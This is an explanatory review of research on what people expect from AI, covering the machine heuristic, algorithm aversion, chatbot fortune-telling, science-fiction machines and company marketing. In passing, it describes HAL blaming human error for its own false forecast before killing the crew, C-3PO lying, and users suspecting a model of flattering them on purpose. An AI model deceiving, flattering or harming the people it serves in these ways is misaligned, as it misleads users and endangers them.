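Careless answers could also produce some of this pattern. A person who clicks without reading will do badly on the test and give answers that average out near the middle of every scale. If attentive people mostly want a human to write editorials and an AI to check facts, careless people would seem more favorable to AI editorials and less favorable to AI fact-checking than attentive people. The last study found this pattern among low scorers. The researchers turned away people who failed attention checks at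 the start, which should have removed the worst cases. They have also published their data, so someone could test this explanation.

### Asking a chatbot for your fortune

People who use a chatbot as an oracle may seem the clearest example of belief in magic. In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,045 posts about the practice from the social networks RedNote and Weibo, and interviewed 20 users. The most common subjects were romance (27% of posts) and careers (23%). Many people asked the model to play a master of Bazi, a traditional Chinese system based on the date and hour of a person's birth. Some asked it to find lost property. One person swore loyalty to DeepSeek because it had said a missing ring was near water, and the ring turned up in the kitchen sink.

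More posts expressed doubt than trust. The researchers classed 36% as sceptical, often because the writer suspected the model of saying nice things on purpose. Another 28% expressed trust, 6% expressed outright distrust, and the rest expressed no view. Yet 61% of all posts were positive about the practice, so at least some of the doubters liked it.

In the interviews, 17 of the 20 users noticed that the model adapted its predictions to their tone and hopes, and two said they expected or were happy to accept this. Participants also rated their confidence about a future event before and after a reading, and the average change was less than ten points out of 100. One participant, already worried about leaving a job, put off resigning after the model advised against it. Lin and colleagues conclude that people used the readings more for comfort than for accurate prediction.

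They attribute part of the appeal to the Barnum effect, the tendency to find general statements personally meaningful because we fill in the details from our own lives. One user resolved to go to bed earlier after being warned to "pay attention to your kidneys," a prediction so vague that it is very hard to prove wrong. ELIZA's users filled in the missing details in much the same way.

Users were less forgiving of the model's arithmetic mistakes. One interviewee thought it foolish for miscalculating their age, and one post complained that it couldn't even get the Bazi right. Some users advised others to have the birth chart generated before asking for the reading. Users asked for something magical and something exact in the same conversation, and they judged the two by different standards.

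The study shows that people can treat a chatbot as an oracle without believing in it, but it can't show how common any of this is. People are more likely to post about a ring found in the sink than about one that stayed lost, and only 7 of the 67 people the researchers invited from RedNote agreed to an interview.

### Why people expect machines to be accurate

The "machine heuristic" is communication researchers' term for the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, objective and consistent than people. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people book airline tickets through an agent that appeared to be either a machine or a human. People were more likely to give their credit card details when the agent appeared to be a machine. Sundar's university, Penn State, reported that the type of agent made no difference to people who didn't believe in the heuristic.

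The heuristic has some basis, since a booking program won't pass on a customer's details in casual conversation. But as Sundar noted, the people who run the program may use the card number for their own purposes. The heuristic can also persist when the machine performs badly. In *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), an experiment with 89 participants, people felt more positive about a machine that recommended videos than about a human who did so, even when the recommendations included inappropriate content.

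*Machine heuristic* (2024), a later paper with almost the same title as Sundar and Kim's, developed a questionnaire to measure the belief, using surveys of 1,129 people in total. It found six groups of words that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. "Rigid" fits poorly with magic, because a rigid machine would not understand a badly worded request. Some people apply the opposite rule of thumb, that machines can't make subtle judgements. These studies deal with security, competence and fairness, and none reports asking whether a machine would give the same output twice.

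Psychologists found a more demanding expectation when they studied automated aids at work, such as programs that help someone spot a target in a picture. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), discusses how people can rely on such an aid too much, which researchers call misuse, or too little, which they call disuse.

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* describes three experiments on the disuse of aids, with nearly 275 students. The students had to detect something in images and could use an aid to help them. When asked, they favoured automated aids over human ones, but during the task they were more likely to neglect the automated aids. The researchers explained the contradiction by supposing that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines hardly ever fail. Someone with this expectation would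 praise machines in general but be unusually put off by one that makes a mistake.

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* divides the expectation into high expectations and all-or-none thinking, which is the belief that a machine either works or is broken. A person can have high expectations of a machine without all-or-none thinking, and would then treat an occasional error as normal.

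In five experiments on what they called algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that this reaction can cost people money. Participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model or on a human, usually themselves, for forecasts such as how well business students would do, and they earned more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. Beforehand, some participants watched the model make forecasts and learned how these turned out, some watched the human, some watched both and some watched neither. The model made mistakes, but fewer than the humans. Yet participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had just seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

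Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, who ran an experiment with simulated medical X-rays, note that more recent studies contradict the earlier evidence for a perfect automation schema. According to the University of Georgia's *People may trust computers more than advice from humans*, people rely on algorithms more as tasks get harder. Both reactions may be real, since trust depends on how hard the task is and whether people have seen the machine fail.

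People often don't see a chatbot's errors. Dietvorst and his colleagues told participants how each forecast turned out, so they could see when the model was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about tenancy law usually gets a fluent answer and never learns whether it was right. This might help explain why regular users in the British survey trusted chatbots more than other people did, although algorithm aversion would lead us to expect that experience had put them off. Users can check the total on a receipt, so one mistake there may damage trust more than a dozen legal errors that nobody notices.

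### Beliefs carried over from ordinary software

The machine heuristic is a general feeling about machines. People also have specific beliefs about software, learned from decades of using it. Boyd Kane's essay on why bosses aren't worried about AI describes five that hold for ordinary programs but, he argues, fail for AI. His main point is sound, but he overstates several details.

**Some people think mistakes in the code cause a model's faults.** Its bad behaviour usually comes from the combined effect of a great deal of its training text. Kane points out that even a program with hundreds of thousands of lines takes up only about 50 megabytes, as much as a small photo album, whereas a model learns from thousands of gigabytes of text. Ordinary code can still cause faults elsewhere in the product, such as when a chatbot loads another customer's saved notes into a conversation.

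**Careful reading will find the fault.** Nobody can trace a model's particular wrong answer to particular training documents, but researchers can often say what kind of mistake it is, such as a slip in a long sum or a guess at something the user never told the model. Kane's claim that nobody understands where a model's mistakes come from is therefore too strong, and he acknowledges in a footnote that researchers have a partial understanding.

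Kane is right that retraining a model can't guarantee that a fixed fault stays fixed. But instead of retraining the model, developers can change the software around it, for instance by passing every sum to a calculator. Fixed bugs can also come back in ordinary software, and programmers write tests to catch them, which Kane mentions in a footnote.

**The same input gives the same output.** Kane concedes too much to the view of AI as ordinary software. He writes that an AI given exactly the same prompt will technically respond in exactly the same way, and that the practical problem is its sensitivity to tiny changes, such as an added question mark. That sensitivity is real, but because of sampling, a user can also get a different reply without changing anything. Kane does mention that companies vary the answers on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that identical prompts get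 identical responses.

**Software can meet a specification.** Kane writes that AI companies can basically only make a model "better", and that nobody knows exactly how to make it write formal emails correctly. Post-training and standing instructions do affect particular behaviours, but he is right that neither guarantees them. He is also right that companies don't know beforehand everything a model will be able to do. For instance, users found out only after release that some models are good at working out where a photograph was taken.

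Kane's description of ordinary software is also a little too simple. He admits that his claims don't hold for programs that run on many computers or do several things at once, as much modern software does. Anyone who has fixed a phone by restarting it has seen a program malfunction for no visible reason. The belief that software is exact is therefore partly a belief about spreadsheets and calculators that people extend to all software.

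Kane also gives no evidence that the public holds these beliefs. One reader without technical training replied that most people they knew had almost no idea how computing works. The Searchlight poll gives Kane some support, since a third of US adults thought programmers had written down rules for how AI should write. But his argument depends most on whether people believe a fault in an AI stays fixed, and nobody seems to have asked them.

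### Enchanted determinism

Early in the twentieth century the German sociologist Max Weber called the decline of magical and religious explanations in modern societies "disenchantment". He meant that modern people, even when they don't understand the technology they use, believe that no mysterious forces are involved and that one can "in principle, master all things by calculation". For example, someone can ride in a lift without knowing how it works, as long as they believe that an engineer does.

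*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) argues that deep learning, the family of methods behind today's AI, doesn't fit Weber's account. Deep learning consists entirely of calculation, but even the experts can't fully explain why it works so well, and they describe it in the language of magic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "still a kind of magic", and Ali Rahimi of Google compared the field to alchemy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made the same comparison in his 1965 report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" to mock researchers who mistook early successes for understanding.

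Campolo and Crawford call the modern way of talking about deep learning "enchanted determinism". It presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, yet able to detect patterns that reveal who people really are. People who believe both claims have a reason to accept what a system produces, because they think it is accurate, and a reason not to ask for an explanation, because they think nobody has one. Advertising may encourage this talk, but Campolo and Crawford argue that it is more than hype, because it is strongest when a system succeeds by its makers' own measure.

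One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used a neural network to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs. The network was right for 81% of the men and 71% of the women, while human judges were right for 61% and 54%. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about orientation than the human brain can interpret. Campolo and Crawford object that the photographs came from a dating site, that the study included only white people and allowed only two sexual orientations, and that it had no direct evidence for the biological theory it favoured, so it offered percentages in place of an explanation.

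Campolo and Crawford are less careful with another example, the program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. One of its moves left Lee speechless, and a reporter described it as beautiful. They reply that the program was only doing mathematical optimization, with "a pattern analysis of every possible move". But Go has far too many possible continuations for any computer to examine them all. AlphaGo relied on its trained networks to pick out the few worth examining, and nobody could have written down in advance how they would do it. Correcting a magical account can easily make the machine sound more like ordinary software than it is.

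Campolo and Crawford use "deterministic" mainly to mean that a system helps to determine what happens to people, rather than in the programmers' sense that it gives the same output each time. A bank's system labels someone a poor credit risk, or a court's system labels a defendant likely to reoffend, and the institution acts on the label while the person has little chance to dispute it. Such a system would still be deterministic in Campolo and Crawford's sense if it gave the same defendant a different score each time it ran.

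### From classifiers to chatbots

Campolo and Crawford wrote about classifiers, systems that sort people or things into categories, and their argument only partly applies to chatbots. A classifier comes with an accuracy figure, such as the 81%, which can keep people from questioning it. A chatbot answers questions about everything from tax to heartbreak, so no single figure describes its accuracy, and people are more likely to be impressed by how well it writes. The person reading the answer is also usually the one who asked for it. The electrician with her shoebox of receipts can add up a few of them herself and ignore the chatbot's total if she doesn't believe it, whereas a defendant can't ignore a risk score.

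Their evidence also comes from the writing of researchers and journalists, so it shows that magic and accuracy go together in public talk, but not that the public believes the two go together. Few people in the British survey trusted a chatbot's information "very much".

People may hold both expectations without a theory that reconciles them, because they can apply each one to a different part of the same job. The electrician can treat interpreting her usual method and adding up the amounts as separate tasks, and she need not notice that the same system does both. The fortune-telling users similarly separated the birth chart from the reading. Films have also shown people robots that are sometimes brilliant and sometimes literal-minded, so the combination may not seem strange.

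Weizenbaum wrote that a person talking to a machine will excuse its odd replies for a while. If the excuses become too elaborate, the person's image of the machine may collapse, and they decide that it isn't so smart after all. This is close to the all-or-none thinking behind expectations of perfect automation. Someone might therefore go from trusting a chatbot with everything to dismissing it as useless, without ever considering that it is good at some things and bad at others.

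Campolo and Crawford's concern about responsibility is the part of their argument that applies best to chatbots. They worry that the makers of a mysterious system can answer any complaint with "how could we have known?" A chatbot company could point to high test scores when it sells the product and to the mystery of neural networks when the product gives someone dangerous advice.

Their argument fully applies when an organisation uses a language model as a classifier. For example, an employer can paste fifty job applications into a chatbot and ask for the best five. The applicants never see the conversation, and the employer may assume the selection is impartial. Asking again might produce a different list, but an employer who thinks of the chatbot as a calculator has no reason to check.

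## What did science fiction teach people to expect?

People read about talking machines and watched them on screen for decades before they could use one. Many of the famous ones are exact, and some also understand whatever anyone says to them. Fiction could therefore have encouraged both mistaken pictures of chatbots, but fictional machines vary a good deal, and it is much easier to describe them than to show that they changed what anyone expects.

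### Four famous machines

In the stories in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), manufacturers build three laws into every robot's brain. A robot may not harm a human or, by doing nothing, let a human come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. People wrote these robots' most basic rules, but many of the plots depend on the rules producing behaviour that nobody predicted. In "Runaround", a man casually orders a robot on Mercury to fetch some selenium from a dangerous pool. The makers gave this expensive model an unusually strong drive to protect itself, and at a certain distance from the pool that drive exactly balances the weakly worded order, so the robot runs in circles. In "Little Lost Robot", an irritated man tells a robot to go and lose itself, and it hides among dozens of identical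 robots.

HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), tells a television interviewer that computers of its series are "foolproof and incapable of error". HAL is also sociable. It plays chess, praises an astronaut's sketches and tactfully asks him whether he has doubts about the mission. Then HAL reports that part of the ship's antenna is about to fail, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with it. When an identical computer on Earth also disagrees with HAL, HAL blames human error. The wrong forecast undermines HAL's claim of infallibility, although viewers may remember the murders that follow better than the forecast.

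The ship's computer in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994) is a clear example of a machine that is both flexible and exact. The crew ask it questions in ordinary sentences, and it answers in a flat voice, often with a precise figure. In one episode, the ship's doctor is trapped in a shrinking bubble of space that she takes for the real world. When she asks the computer about the nature of the universe, it replies that the universe is a roughly spherical region 705 metres across, which is true of the bubble.

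Even this computer can take people too literally. In another episode, an engineer asks it for a Sherlock Holmes mystery for his android colleague Data to solve, with an opponent who can defeat Data. He means an opponent for Data playing Holmes, but the computer creates a villain clever enough to beat Data himself. The villain becomes conscious and starts interfering with the ship.

Data calculates almost instantly and remembers everything, but idioms puzzle him, he hardly ever says "can't" for "cannot", and for most of the series he has no emotions. He tries to learn stand-up comedy in front of a simulated audience, and gives up when he realises that they will laugh at anything he does. A regular viewer could conclude from the ship's computer that a machine will understand any request, or from Data that a machine will never get a joke.

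The idea of combining wide understanding with reliable answers is much older than computers. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), medieval stories told of scholars such as Roger Bacon making a bronze head that could answer any question. The head is usually destroyed at the end, sometimes by a terrified layperson.

The novelist John Scalzi argues in *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI* that writers had no real thinking machine to copy, so they gave film machines the minds of older monsters and legendary creatures. The Terminator is a golem, the clay figure of Jewish legend that carries out its instructions, and the machines of *The Matrix* are vampires. This explains why so many film machines are good at dealing with people, but not Data's arithmetic or HAL's boast, which probably owe more to real computers.

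A few famous characters can't represent the whole genre. Osawa and colleagues (2022) identified 115 AI systems in science fiction films and sorted them into human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure. Oliveira and Yadollahi analysed 34 robot films and franchises and found that relations between robots and people tend to be either friendly or hostile. They also found that fictional robots can often handle complicated social situations and do a range of human jobs, which popular commercial robots could not.

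### A chatbot next to Data and HAL

A language model would be a strange character in most of these stories. It can rewrite a blunt email to sound kind, explain why a pun is funny, and recognise that a man who tells it to get lost wants to be left alone. Data's stiff manner might give him away in a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that language models have passed it.

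Language models proved major open conjectures in 2026, so it is out of date to describe a chatbot as the reverse of Data, charming but hopeless at mathematics. Scalzi's judgement that ingenuity is beyond these systems is out of date for the same reason. He gave the example of C-3PO in *Star Wars*, a robot who hides in a closet, sends the enemy soldiers the wrong way and invents a reason to leave. He wrote that no chatbot would think of such a plan unless it was already in its data.

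The bigger difference is in how the machines go wrong. When a fictional machine says something false, the audience usually learns that it is false and why. C-3PO lies to escape, and HAL's wrong forecast is the turning point of the film. A language model can state a falsehood with no motive to deceive, in wording no different from that of a fact. Scalzi mentions that Google's AI recommended putting glue on pizza, having apparently picked up a joke from Reddit. Someone who learned about machines from films would have been ready for one that coldly refused or rebelled, but not for one that gave bad advice in a friendly tone.

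Most fictional machines also have bodies. The Royal Society suggests this is partly because film and television need something to show, and partly because people imagine machines doing the work of human servants. Exceptions include HAL and the worldwide system in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), which people worship until it breaks down. These resemble a chatbot more than any robot does, but most researchers studying fiction and expectations have asked people about robots.

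### What people expect of robots

Kriz and colleagues (2010) found that science fiction films consistently give robots human-like powers of thought, and that people who saw such powers in film robots tended to expect them in real ones. *Great Expectations?* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2019) describes that result and reports two new studies on social robots, which interact with people by following human social rules.

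In the first study, researchers interviewed thirteen students. Nine brought up robot films, and seven mentioned the fear that robots would rise up against people. The interviewers asked separately what the students expected of robots and what they would like. Students mentioned skill at mathematics or a store of knowledge only when discussing their expectations, and they talked more about feelings when discussing their wishes. Six wanted a robot with empathy, but eight expected robots to be unable to feel it.

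The second study was an online survey of 433 adults, mostly young, well educated and female. Only 46 had met a social robot. On average, respondents had seen 7 of the 16 robot films and series listed and remembered 9 of the 25 robots in them. They also rated statements about what robots can do from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Machine-like skills scored 3.56 on average and human-like skills 1.56.

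These two averages are hard to reconcile with a simple theory that people copy their expectations from films. The list included Wall-E, C-3PO and the robot boy of *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, all of whom have feelings, yet respondents overwhelmingly rejected the idea that real robots have human-like abilities. If films shaped their expectations, people must have believed some parts of the films and discarded others. They might equally have based their expectations on the machines they had at home. Horstmann and Krämer also cite an earlier survey of over 2,000 people by Arras and Cerqui, most of whom expected robots to be precise, reliable and rational, and not to have feelings. That description fits both Data and a pocket calculator, so the expectations could have come from fiction or from everyday machines.

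The survey did find a link between exposure to robots and expectations. After controlling for enthusiasm about technology and how competent people felt with it, Horstmann and Krämer found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on a combined measure of experience with robots rated robots' skills about a third of a standard deviation higher. People who rated the skills higher were in turn more likely to expect robots in their own lives.

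But "experience" in this calculation combined knowledge of fictional robots, watching reports about real ones, and contact with real ones. Although fiction counted most and contact least, the calculation can't show how strong the link would be for fiction alone. Participants also went through the list of film robots before stating their expectations, which may have made them think of films. Horstmann and Krämer write in their summary that media experiences "lead to" high expectations, but they acknowledge in their discussion that a one-time survey can't establish cause and effect.

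### Can fiction take the blame?

People choose what they watch, and a love of gadgets may lead someone both to watch *Star Trek* and to have high hopes for robots. In Horstmann and Krämer's survey, enthusiasm for technology was associated with more exposure to robots and higher expectations. They could adjust for this enthusiasm because they measured it, but people differ in many other ways that influence both their viewing and their beliefs.

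It is even harder to separate the influence of science fiction from that of experience with ordinary computers. Nearly everyone who has seen HAL has also used a calculator, a cash machine and a search engine, all of which encourage the belief that machines are exact. Computers also influenced fiction. *2001* could have HAL boast of never making a mistake because audiences in 1968 already associated computers with accuracy. Films may have spread that belief or only repeated it.

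Studies disagree on whether science fiction is linked to more or less fear of robots, which suggests that its effect isn't strong and simple. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, Riek and colleagues (2011) found, among 287 people, that those who had seen more robot films had more positive attitudes to robots. Penn State's *Hooray for Hollywood robots* describes a study in which older adults who could recall more film robots were less anxious about robots. By contrast, Liang and Lee (2017) found, in a nationally representative sample of 1,541 Americans, that those who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI. Horstmann and Krämer found that the kind of robot matters. People who knew more of the robots that audiences generally see as villains had a stronger expectation that robots would threaten humanity. But knowledge of good and bad film robots,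 reports about real robots and contact with real robots together explained only 5% of the differences between people in this expectation.

In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, Pintér (2026) reviews English-language research published up to 2025 and concludes that fiction's effect on the public depends heavily on context. In an American survey by Brewer and colleagues (2022), watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether people supported AI. Support was higher among fans who followed technology news and lower among those who often talked about technology with other people.

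Pintér found few experiments and no studies that followed people over a long period. Young and Carpenter (2018) ran an experiment within a survey of 1,000 Americans about weapons that select targets without human control. Changing how the questions framed the subject made no significant difference, and neither did simply reminding people of science fiction. But people who watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially when the survey had first reminded them of it. Kumar and Rukmini (2024) had 128 engineering students watch science fiction films and read an article on robots. Afterwards, about half thought a technological takeover was realistic. Pintér points out that nobody had asked the students what they thought beforehand, so the films may not have changed their views.

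Experts may also blame science fiction for public worries about a technology because doing so lets them avoid answering those worries. Jenny Kitzinger (2010) called this the "sci-fi alibi". In an earlier study of 20 British discussion groups, she and Emma Hughes found that people often cited science fiction as a joke or an illustration rather than as a source of facts. That study was about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology, but the same caution applies to language models. Someone who says a chatbot is "like HAL" may only want a quick way to describe a talking computer.

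Nearly all of this research is about fear, attitudes or support. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), a British survey from the same line of work as the Royal Society's report, tested eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, about living without having to work and about living much longer or for ever, produced more excitement than worry. None of the eight was about whether machines always give the same answer or always understand what people mean.

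The Royal Society's report is based on four workshops with more than 150 experts from science, the humanities, journalism and politics. It is a good guide to which stories are common and how specialists think those stories affect people. The experts argued that the public knows little about the technology, so it relies on stories and personal experience. This is plausible, but workshops can't measure how far it is true.

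### Japan, China and Hungary

Most of the research deals with fiction in English. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), a news article that accompanied a Royal Society report, contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, the robot cat of a long-running Japanese series, and says that Japanese fiction more often presents machines as friends or tools. Doraemon is kind, but he is terrified of mice and his gadgets from the future regularly make matters worse, so a child who grew up with him has seen a machine that is warm and fallible. Another Japanese hero, Tetsujin-28, is a giant robot that does nothing without a remote control, so whoever holds the control decides whether it does good or harm.

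Curran and colleagues (2020) compared how American and Chinese newspapers covered AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. The Chinese press presented the program as less of a threat, which the researchers thought was partly because China lacks a tradition of stories in which AI destroys the world. But the two countries' newspapers differ in many other ways, including how much the government controls them.

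For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Without being prompted, 50 of them mentioned science fiction, which Hollywood dominates in Hungary. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of the eight still mentioned it. It also influenced people who didn't watch it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

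Vicsek and Pinter asked the students both what they could imagine and what they thought likely. Most could describe a disaster in detail, often by naming a film, but didn't expect it to happen that way. Their hopeful futures were vaguer and mostly about convenience, such as robots doing the dishes or a house that obeys spoken commands. Researchers who ask only what comes to mind when people think of AI would miss this difference, and might assume that anyone who mentions *The Matrix* expects a future like the film's.

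### Films against first-hand experience

Half of the Budapest interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other half, with different students, in 2024 and 2025. Many students in the first group had used nothing more advanced than a voice assistant such as Siri, and they often assumed that AI would not be capable of real creativity for a long time, if ever. This assumption had largely disappeared in the second group, and some students worried that AI was already taking over artistic work. The second group also relied less on films and more on their own use of chatbots and image generators. The change fits the idea that people turn to fiction when they have no better source of information, though news coverage also changed over the same years.

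Using a chatbot can mislead people. The students who stopped thinking of machines as uncreative had learned something true, but the Searchlight poll suggests that experience with a chatbot doesn't teach people how it works. Some students also took ChatGPT's fluency as a sign that the films might be right.

Brief presentations can change beliefs about chatbots. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants watched less than five minutes of videos about language models before rating what mental capacities the models have, while others gave ratings without watching a video. Presenting the models as companions affected the ratings. Years of films might have a larger effect, although viewers of *Star Trek* know it is fiction, whereas the videos were presented as information about real language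 models.

Researchers could test whether fiction shapes expectations of AI by adapting the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which participants answered questions about AI, read a randomly assigned set of articles and then answered again. The articles could be replaced with a Star Trek episode about Data, an episode in which the ship's computer answers everything correctly, or a drama without any machines. Researchers could then ask participants whether a chatbot would understand a vague request and whether it would give the same answer the next day.

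## What have AI companies told the public?

In late 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "magic intelligence in the sky". OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’*, so Altman was describing something he hoped to build. By 2025 he was using almost the same words about something OpenAI already had. In a video with the designer Jony Ive, made before OpenAI merged with Ive's company io Products, he said, "We have like magic intelligence in The Cloud". *The Lure of Magic* (2025), a blog post by a painter who made four pictures about the remark, complains that "magic intelligence" is a euphemism for AI.

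Few listeners will have taken Altman literally, since people also call a good holiday magical. Some older slogans promise more magic without using the word. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) quotes a description of Google's voice assistant as "the first virtual assistant that truly anticipates your needs". People using a machine that really did this wouldn't have to word their requests carefully, and might not have to make them at all.

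By 2025 many apps marked their AI features with a sparkle, which can also suggest magic because it looks like the glitter from a cartoon wand. Altman made a more definite claim when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. He said using it was like talking to an expert with a PhD. That may be fair for many hard questions, but human experts also tend to know when a question is outside their field, and the comparison may lead people to expect the same of a chatbot.

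Altman has also tried to calm people down. In September 2024, he forecast that AI far beyond human ability could be "a few thousand days" away, which would mean the early 2030s if "a few" is two or three (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). Four months later, when rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI, he called the hype out of control (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). The two statements are consistent, but someone who only half follows the news could easily remember just one of them.

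When the Financial Times asked in 2023 about OpenAI's next model, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that he couldn't tell them exactly what it would do, and added, "It's like a fun guessing game for us." This remark got less attention than his talk of magic, but it was more revealing, because a maker of accounting software would normally know what its next version will do.

### What talk of magic leaves out

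Elish and Boyd (2017), in *Situating Methods in the Magic of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people increasingly put blind faith in technologies that learn from data, and that myths sustain the belief that these systems are magical. They want to separate machine learning from cycles of hype and fear, and to give practitioners a proper method for examining the strengths and weaknesses of an analysis. They suggest thinking of machine learning as a kind of ethnography, the close study of how a group of people lives. A good ethnographer asks how their own position affects what they see, and Elish and Boyd think people who build models should do the same.

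A company might say its system can identify which customers will repay a loan. Whether this is true depends on whose records the company collected, what it counted as repayment, and whether it tested the system on people unlike those in the records. People don't ask about these things when the system is presented as magic, so the company can claim much more than its method supports. Elish and Boyd wrote before ChatGPT, but the problem is at least as bad for chatbots, because no test could cover all their uses.

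Talk of magic also makes AI easier to sell. *How Modes of Myth-Making Affect the Particulars of DS/ML Adoption in Industry*, which builds on Elish and Boyd's work, says that most promotional material presents data science and machine learning as capabilities that a business can simply add on. This makes them easier to sell as products and to explain to customers. But before a business can use methods like those behind AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, someone has to make the problem "sufficiently deterministic, observable, discrete, simulatable, short, evaluable, and well-documented". Unlike Go, which already meets most of these conditions, handling customer complaints meets hardly any.

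Tully, Longoni and Appel suggest in *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It* that marketers emphasize the magic of AI to people who know little about it, but warn that these customers may overestimate what they are buying.

### Promises of control, and the small print

Businesses are usually less interested in wonder than consumers are, so companies that sell AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, tend to promise them control. In October 2025, for example, the software company Salesforce promoted agents that combine a language model's flexible reasoning with "deterministic" workflows.

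This kind of claim can be true, because ordinary code can make an agent check a customer's identity before every discussion of an account. But the language model still works out what the customer wants and writes the reply. A buyer who hears "deterministic" may think the word describes the whole system, or that it means the system will be right. If the model mistakes a complaint about a late parcel for a request to cancel the order, a deterministic workflow will cancel the order.

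Consumers get a different message, a line in the ChatGPT window warning that the chatbot can make mistakes and that people should check important information. Rival products have similar notices. The warning is true, but it is the same for a pancake recipe as for a question about mixing medicines. It doesn't give the chance that a particular answer is wrong, as a weather forecast gives the chance of rain on a particular day. Developers publish error rates on particular tests in technical documents, but few users read them, and the tests may not resemble what a given user wants to do.

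Companies can mislead people about a product by exaggerating its abilities or by saying too little about how often it fails. The claim that a chatbot can draft a tenancy agreement is true if it produces a sound one nineteen times out of twenty, and in a sense it is also true if it does so one time in three, but a landlord would want to know which. Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes don't help much, because they leave out the failure rate.

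### Does the presentation change what people believe?

The oldest of the main experiments on this question, by Khadpe and colleagues, predates ChatGPT and involved no AI. Participants planned a trip from Montreal with what they thought was a chatbot, but five customer-support workers typed the replies, using a database of flights and hotels. The researchers told some participants that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive", and others that it was modelled on an "inexperienced teenager" or a "toddler". A fifth group got no comparison. The workers didn't know which description each participant had read.

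A human was writing the bot's replies, which is how some Americans told Searchlight's pollsters that chatbots work. The researchers excluded 13 people who suspected this, which left 140. Some of the 140 gave confident accounts of how the bot worked. One, a programmer, said that it parsed the user's words and checked them against a database.

After the conversation, people who had heard the bot compared to a toddler or a teenager were keener to keep using it than people who had heard it compared to a professional or an executive (4.25 versus 3.42 on a five-point scale). The level of competence in the description accounted for about 12% of the variation in their answers. Khadpe and colleagues explain this by contrast, meaning that people judge a product by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. Before the conversation, participants who had heard no comparison expected the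 bot to be nearly as usable (2.99) as those who had heard the professional or executive comparison (3.10), while those who had heard the toddler or teenager comparison expected less (2.41). People may therefore have high expectations of a chatbot even when nobody has advertised it to them.

In a separate study, 80 people only read the descriptions and rated how likely they were to try each bot. They favored the bots described as competent, by 2.95 to 1.5, so a company that wants people to sign up has a good reason to promise a lot, even if some of them leave disappointed. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that designers could attract people with a competent image and then lower their expectations as soon as the conversation begins, for instance by having the bot say it is still learning. A spectacular launch followed by a small notice about mistakes looks much like this strategy, whether or not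 anyone planned it.

The results may not hold for a worse product. The hidden workers did the job well, so anyone who expected the bot to perform like a toddler was bound to be pleasantly surprised. If the bot had booked the wrong flight, people might have found the comparison accurate.

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023) describes another experiment, which used real but old chatbots. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had 310 people spend about half an hour with a chatbot for mental health support. They told some participants that it had no motives, some that it cared about its users, and some that it would try to manipulate them. About half of the participants all used the same chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest all used the same version of ELIZA.

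*Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* (Zewe) reports that 88% of people told that the chatbot cared came to believe it, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative did. With GPT-3, trust averaged 5.13 out of 7 in the group told that it cared, 4.59 among those told that it had no motives, and 3.81 among those told that it was manipulative. The gap between the highest and lowest averages is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large for a single statement read before a conversation.

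With ELIZA, the statement made no detectable difference, and trust stayed at about 2 out of 7 whatever people had heard. Unlike some of Weizenbaum's users in the 1960s, these participants weren't fooled, and they rated ELIZA below 1.5 out of 7 for seeming human. A product's description seems to matter more when the product is good enough for people to wonder about it. Current chatbots are far better than GPT-3, so a company's description of them could matter even more, although people can now also compare it with years of their own experience.

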